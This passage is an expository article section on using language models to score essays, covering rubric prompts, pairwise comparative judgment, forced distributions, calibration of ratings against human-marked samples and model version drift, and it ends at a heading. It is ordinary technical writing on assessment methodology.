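*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a short prompt, containing only the names of the qualities and the scale, with one that included the full rubric. The study used nearly 40,000 essays to test five models that anyone can download. The table gives some results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B.

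| What the model scored | Human standard deviation | Standard deviation: short, full | Kappa: short, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, American school essays | 1.01 | 0.72, 0.91 | .53, .60 |
| Cohesion, essays by English learners | 0.66 | 0.56, 0.55 | .57, .41 |
| Grammar, essays by English learners | 0.69 | 0.54, 0.37 | .20, .16 |

When the models gave one overall score, the full rubric improved agreement for all five and removed most of the compression in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings. When they scored several qualities, the short prompt usually did better, and the full rubric made Llama's grammar scores much more compressed. However, on the English learners' essays, which have six scores each, the short prompt did better for two models, worse for two and the same for one.

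Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another. The content of the rubrics could also be responsible, since it includes phrases such as "flexible and effective use" and "sophisticated control", which human markers may apply more gently to people still learning English. The experiment compared bare labels with long rubrics, so it doesn't show how well short descriptions of visible features would work.

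If interference is the problem, asking about each quality in a separate request should reduce it. Sunkavalli found that doing so halved the halo effect in models' scores. But in the essay system with retrieval, separate scoring without examples did not help with extreme scores in set 7.

The right amount of rubric also differs between models. Corsi and colleagues gave three models no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries or the full rubric. The amount of rubric explained 57 percent of the variation in error among Gemini 3 Flash's 27 prompts, with a plausible range of 29 to 78 percent. It made no reliable difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Their errors depended more on whether the prompt told them to give a mark directly, judge three aspects of the essay first or choose a degree class first.

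Even for Gemini, no single amount of rubric detail worked best at all three universities. Gemini with the full rubric was the most accurate combination of model and prompt at one university and the least accurate at another. At the remaining university, Gemini with no rubric was the most accurate. Each university had only about 50 essays, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason to test a prompt from another course before using it.

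### Choosing and testing a prompt

Someone with a supply of marked essays could proceed as follows.

1. Divide the essays into three groups: possible examples, essays for comparing prompts, and essays for a final test. At least two people should have marked each one.
2. Read essays with neighbouring scores side by side and write down the visible differences. Then show the descriptions to a colleague without their scores and ask which score each belongs to. Rewrite any that the colleague misplaces.
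3. Start with a low, a middle and a high example, choosing essays on which the markers agreed, and include the reason for each mark. Add examples near important boundaries if the model copes with more. Keep the lengths similar, so that the assistant doesn't take length as the reason for a high mark.
4. Compare labels alone, short descriptions, and short descriptions with examples. If the essays need several scores, also try a separate request for each quality.
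5. Choose the prompt by its correlation with the human marks and its errors at each reference level, as well as its average error. Then run it once on the final group, which played no part in the choice.

The prompt should not contain an earlier score for the essay being rated. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that were shown such scores and concluded that the scores make the new rating less independent.

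Several patterns in the results suggest that a prompt isn't working as intended.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings change when the examples change order | The assistant copies the last example's score | Use fewer examples |
| Average error falls but correlation doesn't rise | Ratings have bunched around the usual mark | Choose examples closer to the boundaries |
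| The assistant never gives a score that no example has | It treats the examples as a list of options | Add an example of each missing score |
| Assistants agree more with one another but not with people | The descriptions are clear but differ from the markers' standard | Rewrite them from marked essays |

Copying can be hard to spot when the examples' scores are typical of the class. A direct test is to have the assistant rate the same essays twice, once with correctly marked examples that average 55 out of 100 and once with correctly marked examples that average 75. If it has learned the standard, the two sets of ratings should be about the same. If the average rating is 10 points higher with the second set, half of the 20-point difference between the examples has carried over into the ratings. A shift of a point or two is less worrying, since an assistant could reasonably infer from strong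 examples that the class is strong.

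## Rating work by comparison with other work

An assistant that sees one essay at a time has to judge it against an imagined average essay. If the request includes other essays, the assistant can compare them directly. This should widen the spread of ratings, because two essays that both seem "good" in separate chats may look clearly different side by side. Rilke and Sliwka cite studies from 1986 onwards in which people's ratings of employees also became more varied and more accurate when raters compared employees with one another.

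*What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, from No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, argues that people are bad at absolute judgments of any kind. Its evidence includes a game with eight shades of purple. Most players get fewer than half right when they judge each shade on its own, but all eight right when they compare shades. A reader replied that nobody has practised matching numbers to purples, whereas an experienced teacher already has a standard for writing. This fair objection suggests that comparison helps most when the rater's standard is vague or unstable. An assistant's standard can shift by several points with the model, the prompt or the exam.

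### Three tasks for one model

To test rating by comparison, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate people from 1 to 5 on two scales. One scale had ordinary labels, and the other came with a stated distribution of 20 percent for each score.

The first task was to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The prompt gave only names. On the labelled scale, about 60 percent of the executives got a 3. When the prompt stated the distribution, the model put 0.2 percent in the bottom fifth and 3.4 percent in the next fifth. When it rated five executives in one request, the share in the bottom fifth rose to 0.8 percent, or about four people instead of 100.

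In the second task, GPT-5-mini wrote applications of up to 200 words for three entry-level jobs and was told to make each one fit a particular fifth of the quality range. A separate instance then rated them without seeing those instructions. The table shows average ratings for the executives. For the applications, it shows the fitted rating of one from the middle fifth, which deserved a 3.

| | Executives: labels | Executives: stated distribution | Applications: labels | Applications: stated distribution |
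|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Groups of three | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Groups of five | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Groups of five also made the application ratings more accurate. The average distance from the intended quality fell from 0.75 to 0.51 points with ordinary labels and from 0.68 to 0.53 with the stated distribution. In groups of five with the stated distribution, each score went to roughly 20 percent of the applications, as it should have. But those ratings were no more accurate than those with ordinary labels, because the model gave about the right number of 1s and 5s but didn't always give them to the right applications.

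A rater could also meet the 20 percent target by ranking the five applications in each group and giving one a 1, one a 2 and so on. The groups were random, so few contained exactly one application from each fifth of the field. Even with perfect rankings, this method would produce an average error of 0.59 points. GPT-5-mini's error was slightly lower, so it probably did more than rank each group.

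The intended quality of an application is an imperfect standard for judging its rating. A model told to write a bottom-fifth application may write a better one, and an accurate rating would then look lenient. The published instruction for the second-best level also describes it as both "top 40%" and the "second-worst quality tier", so some of those applications may be weaker than their label.

In the third task, the quality of the work had been measured. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. The model received a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.5), and had to estimate that worker's result on all ten pages. Some pages allowed less time than others, so the result on one page was a noisy guide to the overall result.

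The best estimate therefore lies between the page result and the average, and the model's ratings were very close to it. For a worker with 3 of 10 images right, the model's fitted rating was 36 out of 100. The human raters in Kusterer and Sliwka's original experiment, who had the same information, gave such a worker about 35. When the rating decided the worker's bonus, the human rating rose to about 45, while the model's stayed at 36. Human raters also differed widely from one another on identical results, while the model's ratings hardly varied. After allowing for how misleading each page was, the model's errors were about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

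The model still gave 56.5 percent of these workers a 3 on the labelled five-point scale. With the stated distribution, both the leniency and the central tendency disappeared, even though the model rated each worker separately.

### Why the average rose in one task and fell in another

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison counteracts whichever error is stronger. The executives' ratings had bunched at 3. Spreading them out should have moved some up and some down, but the model rarely gave ratings below 3, so they mostly moved up. The weak applications had been getting 2s, 3s and even 4s, and a strong application beside them made the inflation easier to see.

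This explanation fits both results, but the researchers worked it out afterwards from only two tasks. It also accounts for compression better than leniency. With the stated distribution, the executives' average should have been 3, but comparison moved it further from 3.

The tasks differed in the information they gave the model, which may matter more. The model could compare the texts of the five applications in one request, but for the five executives it had only names and had to rely on whatever it remembered about them. The workers' task provided no one to compare with, but it included the average and standard deviation, which showed where any result stood among all the workers. The model may also avoid giving the lowest score to real, named people. Rating the executives from anonymous company results would help to separate these explanations.

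Kay and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since putting 50 essays in one chat made ChatGPT's marks higher and more compressed. But a long chat is a different kind of comparison, because the assistant rates the early essays before it sees the later ones, whereas GPT-5-mini received all five applications at once. A user who wants the benefit of comparison can put a few pieces in a single request and ask for all the ratings together. Wang and colleagues note that judging many pieces at once is harder and makes their order matter more, so the request is worth repeating with the pieces shuffled.

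### From pairs to a scale

Comparative judgment drops the numbers altogether. A judge sees two essays and says which is better, and a statistical model turns many such verdicts into a score for each essay. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Most researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies to papers submitted to conferences:

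P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

θ is the strength of a piece. Two equally strong pieces each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 in θ raises the stronger piece's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely.

When a judge compares two essays, only the difference between their strengths affects the result, so ordinary leniency cancels out. A judge who thinks too highly of every essay still has to choose one from each pair. For the same reason, the verdicts alone can't show whether the essays are good.

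A teacher can mark a new essay by comparing it with essays that already have marks. Suppose there are 20 of these, four at each of five different marks. In earlier comparisons, the higher-marked of two essays 10 marks apart won 73 percent of the time, so 10 marks equal 1 unit of strength. An assistant compares the new essay with all 20.

| Agreed mark | Strength | New essay's wins out of 4 | Wins predicted at a strength of 0.6 |
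|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 55 | −1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 65 | 0 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 12 | 12.0 |

The new essay's strength is the value at which the formula predicts the 12 wins it got. The formula predicts 10 wins for a strength of 0, 13.3 for a strength of 1, and 12 for a strength of 0.6. The essay's strength is therefore 0.6, and its mark is 65 + 6 = 71.

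The margin of error is about ±11 marks, which is wide for 20 comparisons. Halving it would take about 80 comparisons. Comparisons between essays of similar quality are the most informative, and each comparison with an essay marked 45 adds only about a quarter as much information as one with an essay marked 75. If the new essay won all 20 comparisons, the formula would give it no finite strength, so the collection needs some essays better than any the teacher expects to receive.

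### Do assistants judge pairs better than they mark?

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested comparing essays in pairs, using the ASAP school essays and essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Five models from 2023 and 2024 either scored each essay directly or judged 5,000 sampled pairs. The table gives average kappa against the human scores for four of them.

| Model | ASAP: direct | ASAP: pairs | TOEFL: direct | TOEFL: pairs |
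|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .51 | .65 | .24 | .65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .43 | .63 | .12 | .66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .19 | .67 | .02 | .63 |
| Mistral 7B | .43 | .62 | .13 | .54 |

Comparing essays in pairs worked much better than scoring them directly, but some of the gain may not come from better judgment. The researchers stretched the pair results so that the weakest essay got the lowest possible score and the strongest got the highest. Kappa falls when ratings are lenient or compressed, so stretching the direct scores might have raised their kappa too. To turn verdicts into scores, the researchers also used a small neural network that had information about each essay's text. With GPT-4o, this method beat the plain Bradley–Terry model at every number of pairs tested.

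Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, compared ranking and scoring on the same answers. GPT-4 and three human examiners ranked the answers in 60 sets of five short answers from a German economics course, then gave them points. When GPT-4 replaced one of the examiners, agreement on rankings within the team did not fall. The results for points were weaker, and GPT-4 was more generous than the examiners and favoured longer answers. Generosity cannot affect a ranking, because every set must have a best and a worst answer.

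The largest figures come from No More Marking, a company that sells the method. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces by English pupils aged 11 to 14, and reports that its AI judges agreed with 83 percent of 133,983 decisions by teachers. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes an earlier trial in which the AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions, compared with 87 percent agreement between humans in a previous assessment. These percentages depend on which pieces are paired, since almost any judge can tell an excellent essay from a very poor one. The company also says that its earlier attempts at direct marking by AI worked less well, but gives no comparable figures.

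High consistency does not by itself show that a judge is accurate, since a judge who always prefers the longer essay would also be very consistent. RM Compare's *Beyond the Black Box*, a vendor's summary of a study of 90 Arabic essays, reports a reliability of .98 for GPT-4o's pair judgments and .83 for the experts', but a correlation of only .67 between GPT-4o's results and the experts'.

Comparing essays in pairs may also work well partly because each essay gets many judgments. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested this with human examiners and English essays by 16-year-olds. The last column shows the correlation between the results and the same students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

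| Method | Judgments per essay | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | .60 to .64 |
| Simplified marking | 1 | .62 |
| Simplified marking | 3 | .71 |
| Pairs | 4 | .61 |
| Pairs | 10 | .71 |
| Pairs | About 19 | .74 |

In simplified marking, examiners chose a broad level for each of two qualities rather than an exact mark. Three such marks predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did. The methods used different essays, so small differences between them mean little, but the table shows no advantage for comparing over marking once several people have marked each essay. A fair test on assistants would give both methods the same number of requests. Shibata and Miyamura compared thousands of pair judgments with direct scoring of each essay, so their study doesn't settle whether comparing is better.

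### What comparison costs

Assistants sometimes choose an essay because of where it appears in the request. When Shibata and Miyamura swapped the two essays, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 10 percent of the ASAP pairs and 17 percent of the TOEFL pairs. Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 43 and 51 percent. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubled the number of requests but barely changed GPT-4o's kappa, so asking in both orders matters most for weaker models.

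Verdicts on nearly equal work are also unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models picked winners between answers whose direct scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and the winner often changed when the models judged the same pair again. This instability does little harm across many comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model equal essays each win about half the time. But it misleads a student who compares two drafts once and treats the winner as clearly better. Allowing ties and repeating the request would show how close the drafts are.

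Comparison can also give more weight to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when a judge likes such features, they sway its pair judgments more than its direct scores. If two essays are about equally good, the judge may choose the one with the more confident tone. Wang and colleagues cite similar results for length and tone, but they also cite a study in which text written to fool the judge worked better against direct scoring than against comparison.

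The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of essays. There are 435 pairs among 30 essays and 44,850 among 300, and asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. A sample of pairs is enough, however. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of human comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally sufficient. Since each comparison involves two pieces, 300 essays would need about 1,500. That figure of ten may not suit assistants, whose errors are more likely to repeat from one comparison to the next.

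When a judge compares only a sample of the pairs, counting wins slightly underrates essays that happened to be paired with strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for opponents' strength. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that earlier research found the two methods performed almost identically when a judge had compared every pair, and that Bradley–Terry did slightly better when some pairs were missing.

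Comparing every piece of work with a single reference piece takes fewer comparisons than comparing all possible pairs, but the resulting ranking depends on which reference is chosen. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 AI models by comparing their answers with those of a single reference model. When the reference was a middling model, the ranking correlated at up to .96 with the one from all possible pairs. When it was o3, the strongest model, the correlation was .82. o3 beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 questions, and those results could not show which rivals were better. The same reasoning applies to essays, so a single excellent essay is a poor choice as the only comparison.

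The essays with agreed marks often take the most effort to obtain, and they have to answer a similar task. Without them, comparison gives only relative results. Kinnear and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry scores average about zero in any set of work, so a strong class and a weak one both average zero. Converting these scores into marks requires at least two essays with different agreed marks, to set both the level and the size of a unit. More than two are better, because with only two, an error in either mark would affect everyone's.

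### Forced distributions

An assistant that is told what share of work to expect at each rating can still miss those shares, whereas a forced distribution guarantees them. For example, a university may rank all the essays and give an A to the top 20 percent and a B to the next 35 percent. Al Zubaer and colleagues explain that universities use such grade curves to prevent grade inflation and keep lecturers consistent. Under such a curve, the rater's leniency and compression don't affect the grades, because the rule fixes both the average and the spread.

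The rule also fixes the share of work that gets each grade when the group is unusual. Suppose the essays in an ordinary class deserve an average of 62 and those in a selective class an average of 70, both with a standard deviation of 8. An essay that deserves a 71 is in the top fifth of the ordinary class but only the middle fifth of the selective one. If the bottom fifth of each class fails, some essays in the selective class will fail despite deserving marks in the low 60s. In an unusually weak class, a bad essay could get an A because the others are worse.

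Small groups are often unrepresentative by chance. If a teacher draws five essays at random from a large pool, the probability that they include exactly one from each fifth of the pool is 4 percent. A rule that assigns each of five scores once in every group would give at least one essay the wrong score in 96 percent of groups, even if the ranking were perfect.

A rater can produce a correct distribution without being able to judge the work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* found that the models ranked the essays no better than chance. A forced distribution would still have assigned a full set of As and fails based on that ranking.

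Forcing ratings into a set distribution makes sense when the number of places is fixed, as with five prizes or 20 interviews. It is also reasonable for large groups that resemble one another, such as successive years of a national exam. For a single class, it is safer to compare its essays with marked essays from other classes. If a selective class is better, its essays will win more of those comparisons and keep their higher marks.

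## Converting raw ratings with a human-marked sample

A teacher can also use essays that people have already marked to correct an assistant's ordinary ratings, without comparing essays in pairs. The assistant rates the marked essays, and the teacher sees which mark usually goes with each rating and uses this to convert the ratings of new essays. This is a form of calibration, which means adjusting ratings so that each number corresponds to something people can check, such as the average mark people give to essays with that rating.

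### The procedure

1. Draw pieces at random from the kind of work the assistant will rate, and have at least two people mark each one.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the scale and the number of runs per piece, and have the assistant rate the sample.
3. Fit a conversion using most of the sample.
4. Test the conversion on the remaining pieces and compare its error with that of the raw ratings.
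5. Keep the marked pieces. After a change of model or prompt, have the assistant rate them again and fit a new conversion. A new type of work needs new marked pieces.

The test needs separate pieces because any conversion fits the sample it was calculated from. An offset calculated from ten essays brings the average error on those ten to zero, even if it is wrong for other essays.

When marked pieces are scarce, each one can be used for both fitting and testing. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from a panel of medical experts to convert the scores that three language models gave to diagnoses. The study split the sample into fifths, fitted the conversion on four of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. It then fitted the final conversion on all 330 scores. The paper reports both the raw and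 the converted scores, so readers can see how much the conversion changed them.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives two conditions for a valid conversion. The marked sample must come from the same mix of work as the later ratings, and neither the assistant nor the human markers may change how they rate work in between. A sample with equal numbers of essays at each human mark fails the first condition and makes a regression line too steep for ordinary work.

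### Four ways to convert a rating

In the running example, the reference marks average 66 with a standard deviation of 8, and the assistant's ratings average 72 with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between them is 0.5. The table shows how each conversion changes two raw ratings, and the mean squared error it would leave if these figures were known exactly.

| Conversion | Formula | Raw 66 becomes | Raw 75 becomes | Mean squared error |
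|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 | 75 | 85 |
| Subtract the offset | rating − 6 | 60 | 69 | 49 |
| Match mean and spread | 66 + (8/3) × (rating − 72) | 50 | 74 | 64 |
| Regression | 66 + 0.5 × (8/3) × (rating − 72) | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Match percentiles | The reference mark with the same rank | 50 | 74 | 64 |

Subtracting the offset corrects leniency but not compression. Matching mean and spread also stretches the ratings until their standard deviation matches the human value of 8. A raw 75 is one standard deviation above the assistant's average, so it becomes 74, which is one standard deviation above the human average.

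Regression uses the straight line that predicts the reference marks from the ratings, so a raw 75 becomes 70, the average reference mark of essays rated 75.

A rating of 75 is higher than about 84 percent of the assistant's ratings, so percentile matching converts it to the mark that is higher than 84 percent of the reference marks. If both distributions are bell-shaped, that mark is 74, the same result as matching mean and spread. The two methods differ when the distributions have different shapes, for instance when the assistant's ratings cluster near the top of the scale and the human marks don't.

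### Why restoring the full spread adds error

Matching the spread gives essays rated 75 a mark that is, on average, 4 points too high. It converts a raw 78 to 82, but human markers give such essays an average of only 74, so the error doubles to 8 points. Below the average, the converted marks are too low by the same amounts. These errors account for the whole difference between 48 and 64.

The total of 64 is also the error of giving every essay a 66 without reading it. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, shows that this always happens at a correlation of 0.5. Writing s for the standard deviation of the reference marks and r for the correlation, the mean squared errors are:

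matching mean and spread: 2 × s² × (1 − r)

regression: s² × (1 − r²)

Moses takes the square root of each figure to get the typical error, then compares it with the error of a constant guess. At a correlation of .50, regression's error is 13 percent smaller than the constant guess's, while matching's is the same size. At .40, matching's error is 10 percent larger than the constant guess's. At .80 or above, the two methods differ by three percentage points or less, so the choice between them hardly matters for an assistant that marks exams as accurately as Gemini 3 Flash marked the computer vision exam. It matters a good deal for essays, where many of the correlations are around .5.

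Still, keeping the full spread of scores helps because regression usually predicts high scores too low and low scores too high. Lamu (2020) describes this problem in *Does linear equating improve prediction in mapping?*, a study that converts scores between health questionnaires. To correct it, Lamu stretched the regression's predictions to match the average and spread of the observed scores.

In the running example, essays with a reference mark of 82 average 70 after regression and 74 after matching. Matching therefore underrates the strongest writers by 8 points instead of 12, but it makes random errors larger for everyone.

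The full spread also suits an exam board that needs the right number of passes. With a pass mark of 60, matching fails 23 percent of the essays, which is the correct share, while regression fails only 7 percent. But fewer than half of the essays that fail after matching should have failed, and matching puts slightly more essays on the wrong side of the pass mark than regression does (24 percent, compared with 21).

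The full spread can also be used to put several assistants on one scale. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the success of recorded conversations between strangers, using the participants' own survey answers as the reference. They measured how far each set of ratings was from the human distribution, with 0 meaning identical. With a sample of 32 randomly chosen conversations, matching the mean and spread reduced this distance from 0.70 to 0.51, while it was 0.77 after regression.

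Ratings with a human-looking distribution can still be inaccurate for individual conversations, however. The models' rank correlations with the participants' answers were at most .32. If the ordinary correlation was similar, Moses's formula implies that the typical error of the matched ratings was about 17 percent larger than the error from giving every conversation the average rating.

### Tests on real ratings

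Sunkavalli tested conversions on the Portuguese practice essays, which human markers had scored out of 1,000. The figures are averages for 12 models over 200 random splits of the essays, with each conversion tested on 400 essays not used to fit it. The error is the root mean squared error.

| Conversion | Marked essays used | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
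| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| "Linear equating" | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile matching | 100 | 178 |

Estimating the offset from ten human-marked essays gave more than three quarters of the improvement gained from 100. The linear method did slightly better than the offset, but the difference could be due to chance.

"Linear equating" usually means matching mean and spread. Sunkavalli gives no formula, but the reported error of 154 points fits regression much better. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' correlations with them averaged about .515. With those figures, regression should leave an error of about 154 points, while matching mean and spread should leave about 177. Confusing the two methods would not be unusual, since Moses quotes a textbook that describes linear equating as regression.

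The same calculation suggests that percentile matching's error of 178 points comes almost entirely from restoring the full spread, which alone should leave an error of about 177 at these correlations. A larger sample would then barely reduce it. Sunkavalli instead attributes the error to overfitting, meaning that the conversion followed chance features of the sample.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) judged percentile matching more favourably in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They compared 17 conversion methods on five collections of work, such as chatbot answers and news summaries, all marked from 1 to 5. Their own version of percentile matching, which updates as marks arrive, ranked first overall.

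Percentile matching did better mainly on the shape of the distribution. It cut the distance from the human distribution by 28 percent, compared with 1 percent for regression, but their average errors were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.55 points. Moses's formulas predict larger errors when converted ratings have the full spread of human ratings, and these results don't show that. One possible reason is that the formulas concern squared errors, which count large misses more heavily than an average error does. Percentile matching also has only five values to estimate on a five-score scale, far fewer than on Sunkavalli's scale, which has many possible totals.

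A conversion's effects are easiest to see at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 points and examined Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models.

| Conversion for Nova Lite | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset from 100 essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Percentile matching | 14% | 14% | 28% |

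All the percentages are shares of the whole set of essays. Subtracting the offset removed most of the wrong fails but created many wrong passes, and a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Percentile matching misclassified slightly more essays, but its wrong fails and wrong passes were equal, so about the right number passed. Sunkavalli concludes that even after conversion, none of the models was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

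Some of these misclassifications may come from errors in the human marks. Two people marked Set 1 of the English essays, which allows a fairer comparison. By the second marker's standard, the models wrongly failed between 11 and 86 percent of all essays before any conversion, with a median of 66 percent, while the first marker wrongly failed 4 percent.

### How many marked pieces it takes

The number of pieces needed to detect an offset is easy to confuse with the number needed to measure it well enough to correct it. Kucia and colleagues studied the first. For each combination of model, prompt and quality, they looked for the smallest sample, in steps of five essays, whose 95 percent margin of error for the offset excluded zero.

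The median was ten essays in the American school collection and five in each of the two collections by English learners. The largest was 1,460. Kucia and colleagues tested the two parts of each collection separately. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on three qualities, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Average offset: short prompt, full rubric | Essays needed: short prompt | Essays needed: full rubric |
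|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04, −0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| Conventions, such as punctuation | −1.05, −1.03 | 5 | 5 |
| Content | +0.18, +0.02 | 95 to 100 | 340, or not found |

Content needs more essays because its offset is small compared with how much the model's error varies from one essay to the next. The required number is roughly (1.96 × standard deviation of the errors / offset)². With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, it takes about 3 essays to detect an offset of 1.04 and about 96 to detect an offset of 0.18. An offset close to zero can take thousands, but correcting it would barely change the ratings.

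These are minimum figures. A sample of exactly the required size would reveal the offset only about half the time, because chance makes the estimate too small as often as too large. Doubling the sample raises the probability to about 80 percent.

Correcting an offset accurately takes more essays than detecting it. With the same standard deviation, a sample of five essays would give the grammar offset to within about 0.8 points. That is enough to show that the model is harsh, but the right correction could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. With 100 essays, the margin would be about ±0.2 points.

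A conversion needs more marked pieces when more values have to be estimated from the sample. An offset is one number, so 10 to 30 pieces may be enough for a useful correction. Regression also needs a slope, which can be estimated only roughly in the running example, even from 100 essays. Subasic and colleagues found that with 200 marked pieces, the average error was typically 5 or 6 percent above the lowest their methods reached, and with 100 it was about 9 percent above.

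Curved conversions need even larger samples. Morandi compared regression with a small neural network that can learn a curve. With 100 marked answers, the two were about equally accurate on individual answers. With 1,500, which is more than most teachers could get marked, the network's average error was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for regression. The test favoured the network because Morandi used a simulated assistant with a curve built into its scores. The reference marks also came from GPT-4 rather than human markers.

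### When the model changes

A conversion applies to one version of one model. Sunkavalli measured five changes of version by having both versions mark the same Portuguese essays.

| Change | Shift in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

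All five shifts were too large to be chance, and their direction varied even within the Claude Sonnet series. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, even though its pupils wrote as well as before. A correction that suits one model can also be wrong for the next. Nova Lite marked 148 points too low, so a school might have added 148 points to each essay's mark. If it kept doing so with Nova 2 Lite, its marks would be 125 points too high on average.

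On average, fitting a separate offset for each version using 100 marked essays removed almost all of the false decline between the Sonnet versions. A single attempt would usually come within 13 points of the right correction.

Some services replace a model but keep its name, so the user may not know that it has changed. An easy way to detect a change is to have the assistant regularly rate the same set of essays and compare the new ratings with the old ones. This requires no new human marks. It also requires few essays, because comparing ratings of the same work cancels out differences in quality.

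With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The Opus shift of 19 points is harder to detect because the difference between two versions varies from essay to essay. Even in the steadiest of the five pairs, that difference had a standard deviation of 47 points, so 20 essays give a margin of error of about ±22 points, wider than the shift. With 100 essays the margin shrinks to about ±9, and Sunkavalli found that a check of that size detected the Opus shift 99 percent of the time.

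The check has a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, so a school that ran it every week would expect two or three false alarms a year. Repeating the ratings before fitting a new conversion would rule out most of them. Comparing averages also misses a version whose ratings have the same average but cluster more tightly around it, so the spread is worth checking too. If the change is real, the school can have the new version rate the whole marked sample and refit the conversion, because the human marks are still valid.

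### What a conversion cannot repair

A conversion can change what a rating means, but it cannot separate two essays that got the same rating. The imaginary rater gave every essay a 7 or an 8. The five essays with a 7 had reference marks averaging 3.4, and the five with an 8 averaged 6.6. Converting the ratings to these averages makes them far more informative, but all five essays with an 8 would get a 6.6, even though their reference marks ranged from 5 to 8.

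Conversion doesn't improve the ranking either. Subasic and colleagues found a median rank correlation of .494 with human marks both before and after conversion. When Züfle and colleagues applied their conversions to a new set of phone calls about booking or changing flights, the models' ratings moved much closer to one another. But always choosing the shorter of two calls identified the more successful one 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. People agreed with one another 84 percent of the time.

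Morandi suggests that a regression slope below about 0.3 means the assistant's ratings have almost no relation to the human marks, and that the prompt should be changed. Correlation is a safer guide, because the slope also depends on how widely the ratings and marks are spread. If an assistant's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the human marks but spread twice as widely, the slope is only 0.25, yet regression would still correct the ratings well.

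A conversion can also fail when applied to a different group. Suppose the assistant in the running example rates a selective class whose essays deserve an average of 74 instead of 66. Its ratings are so compressed that they average only 73.5, up from 72. Regression converts that to 68, subtracting the offset gives 67.5, and matching mean and spread gives 70. All three results are too low because each method converts a rating slightly above the old average rating into a mark slightly above the old average mark.

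A conversion can lose more accuracy when the task changes than when the class changes. When Sunkavalli compared the Portuguese and English essays, the models' severity relative to human markers shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The language, rubric, students and markers all differed, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Subasic and colleagues had the least success with a collection in which each question had its own rubric. A raw 4 meant different things on different questions, and none of the 17 methods could convert it reliably.

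## Telling the user what the number means

When a teacher converts an assistant's 75 into a 70, the student who receives the 70 doesn't know what it stands for unless someone explains it. *Reporting Scores and Other Results* (Zenisky, O'Donnell and Hambleton, 2025), a handbook chapter on exam results, lists "What does your score mean?" among the basic questions people ask. Earlier editions of the handbook, going back to 1951, had no chapter on reporting.

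### Three meanings

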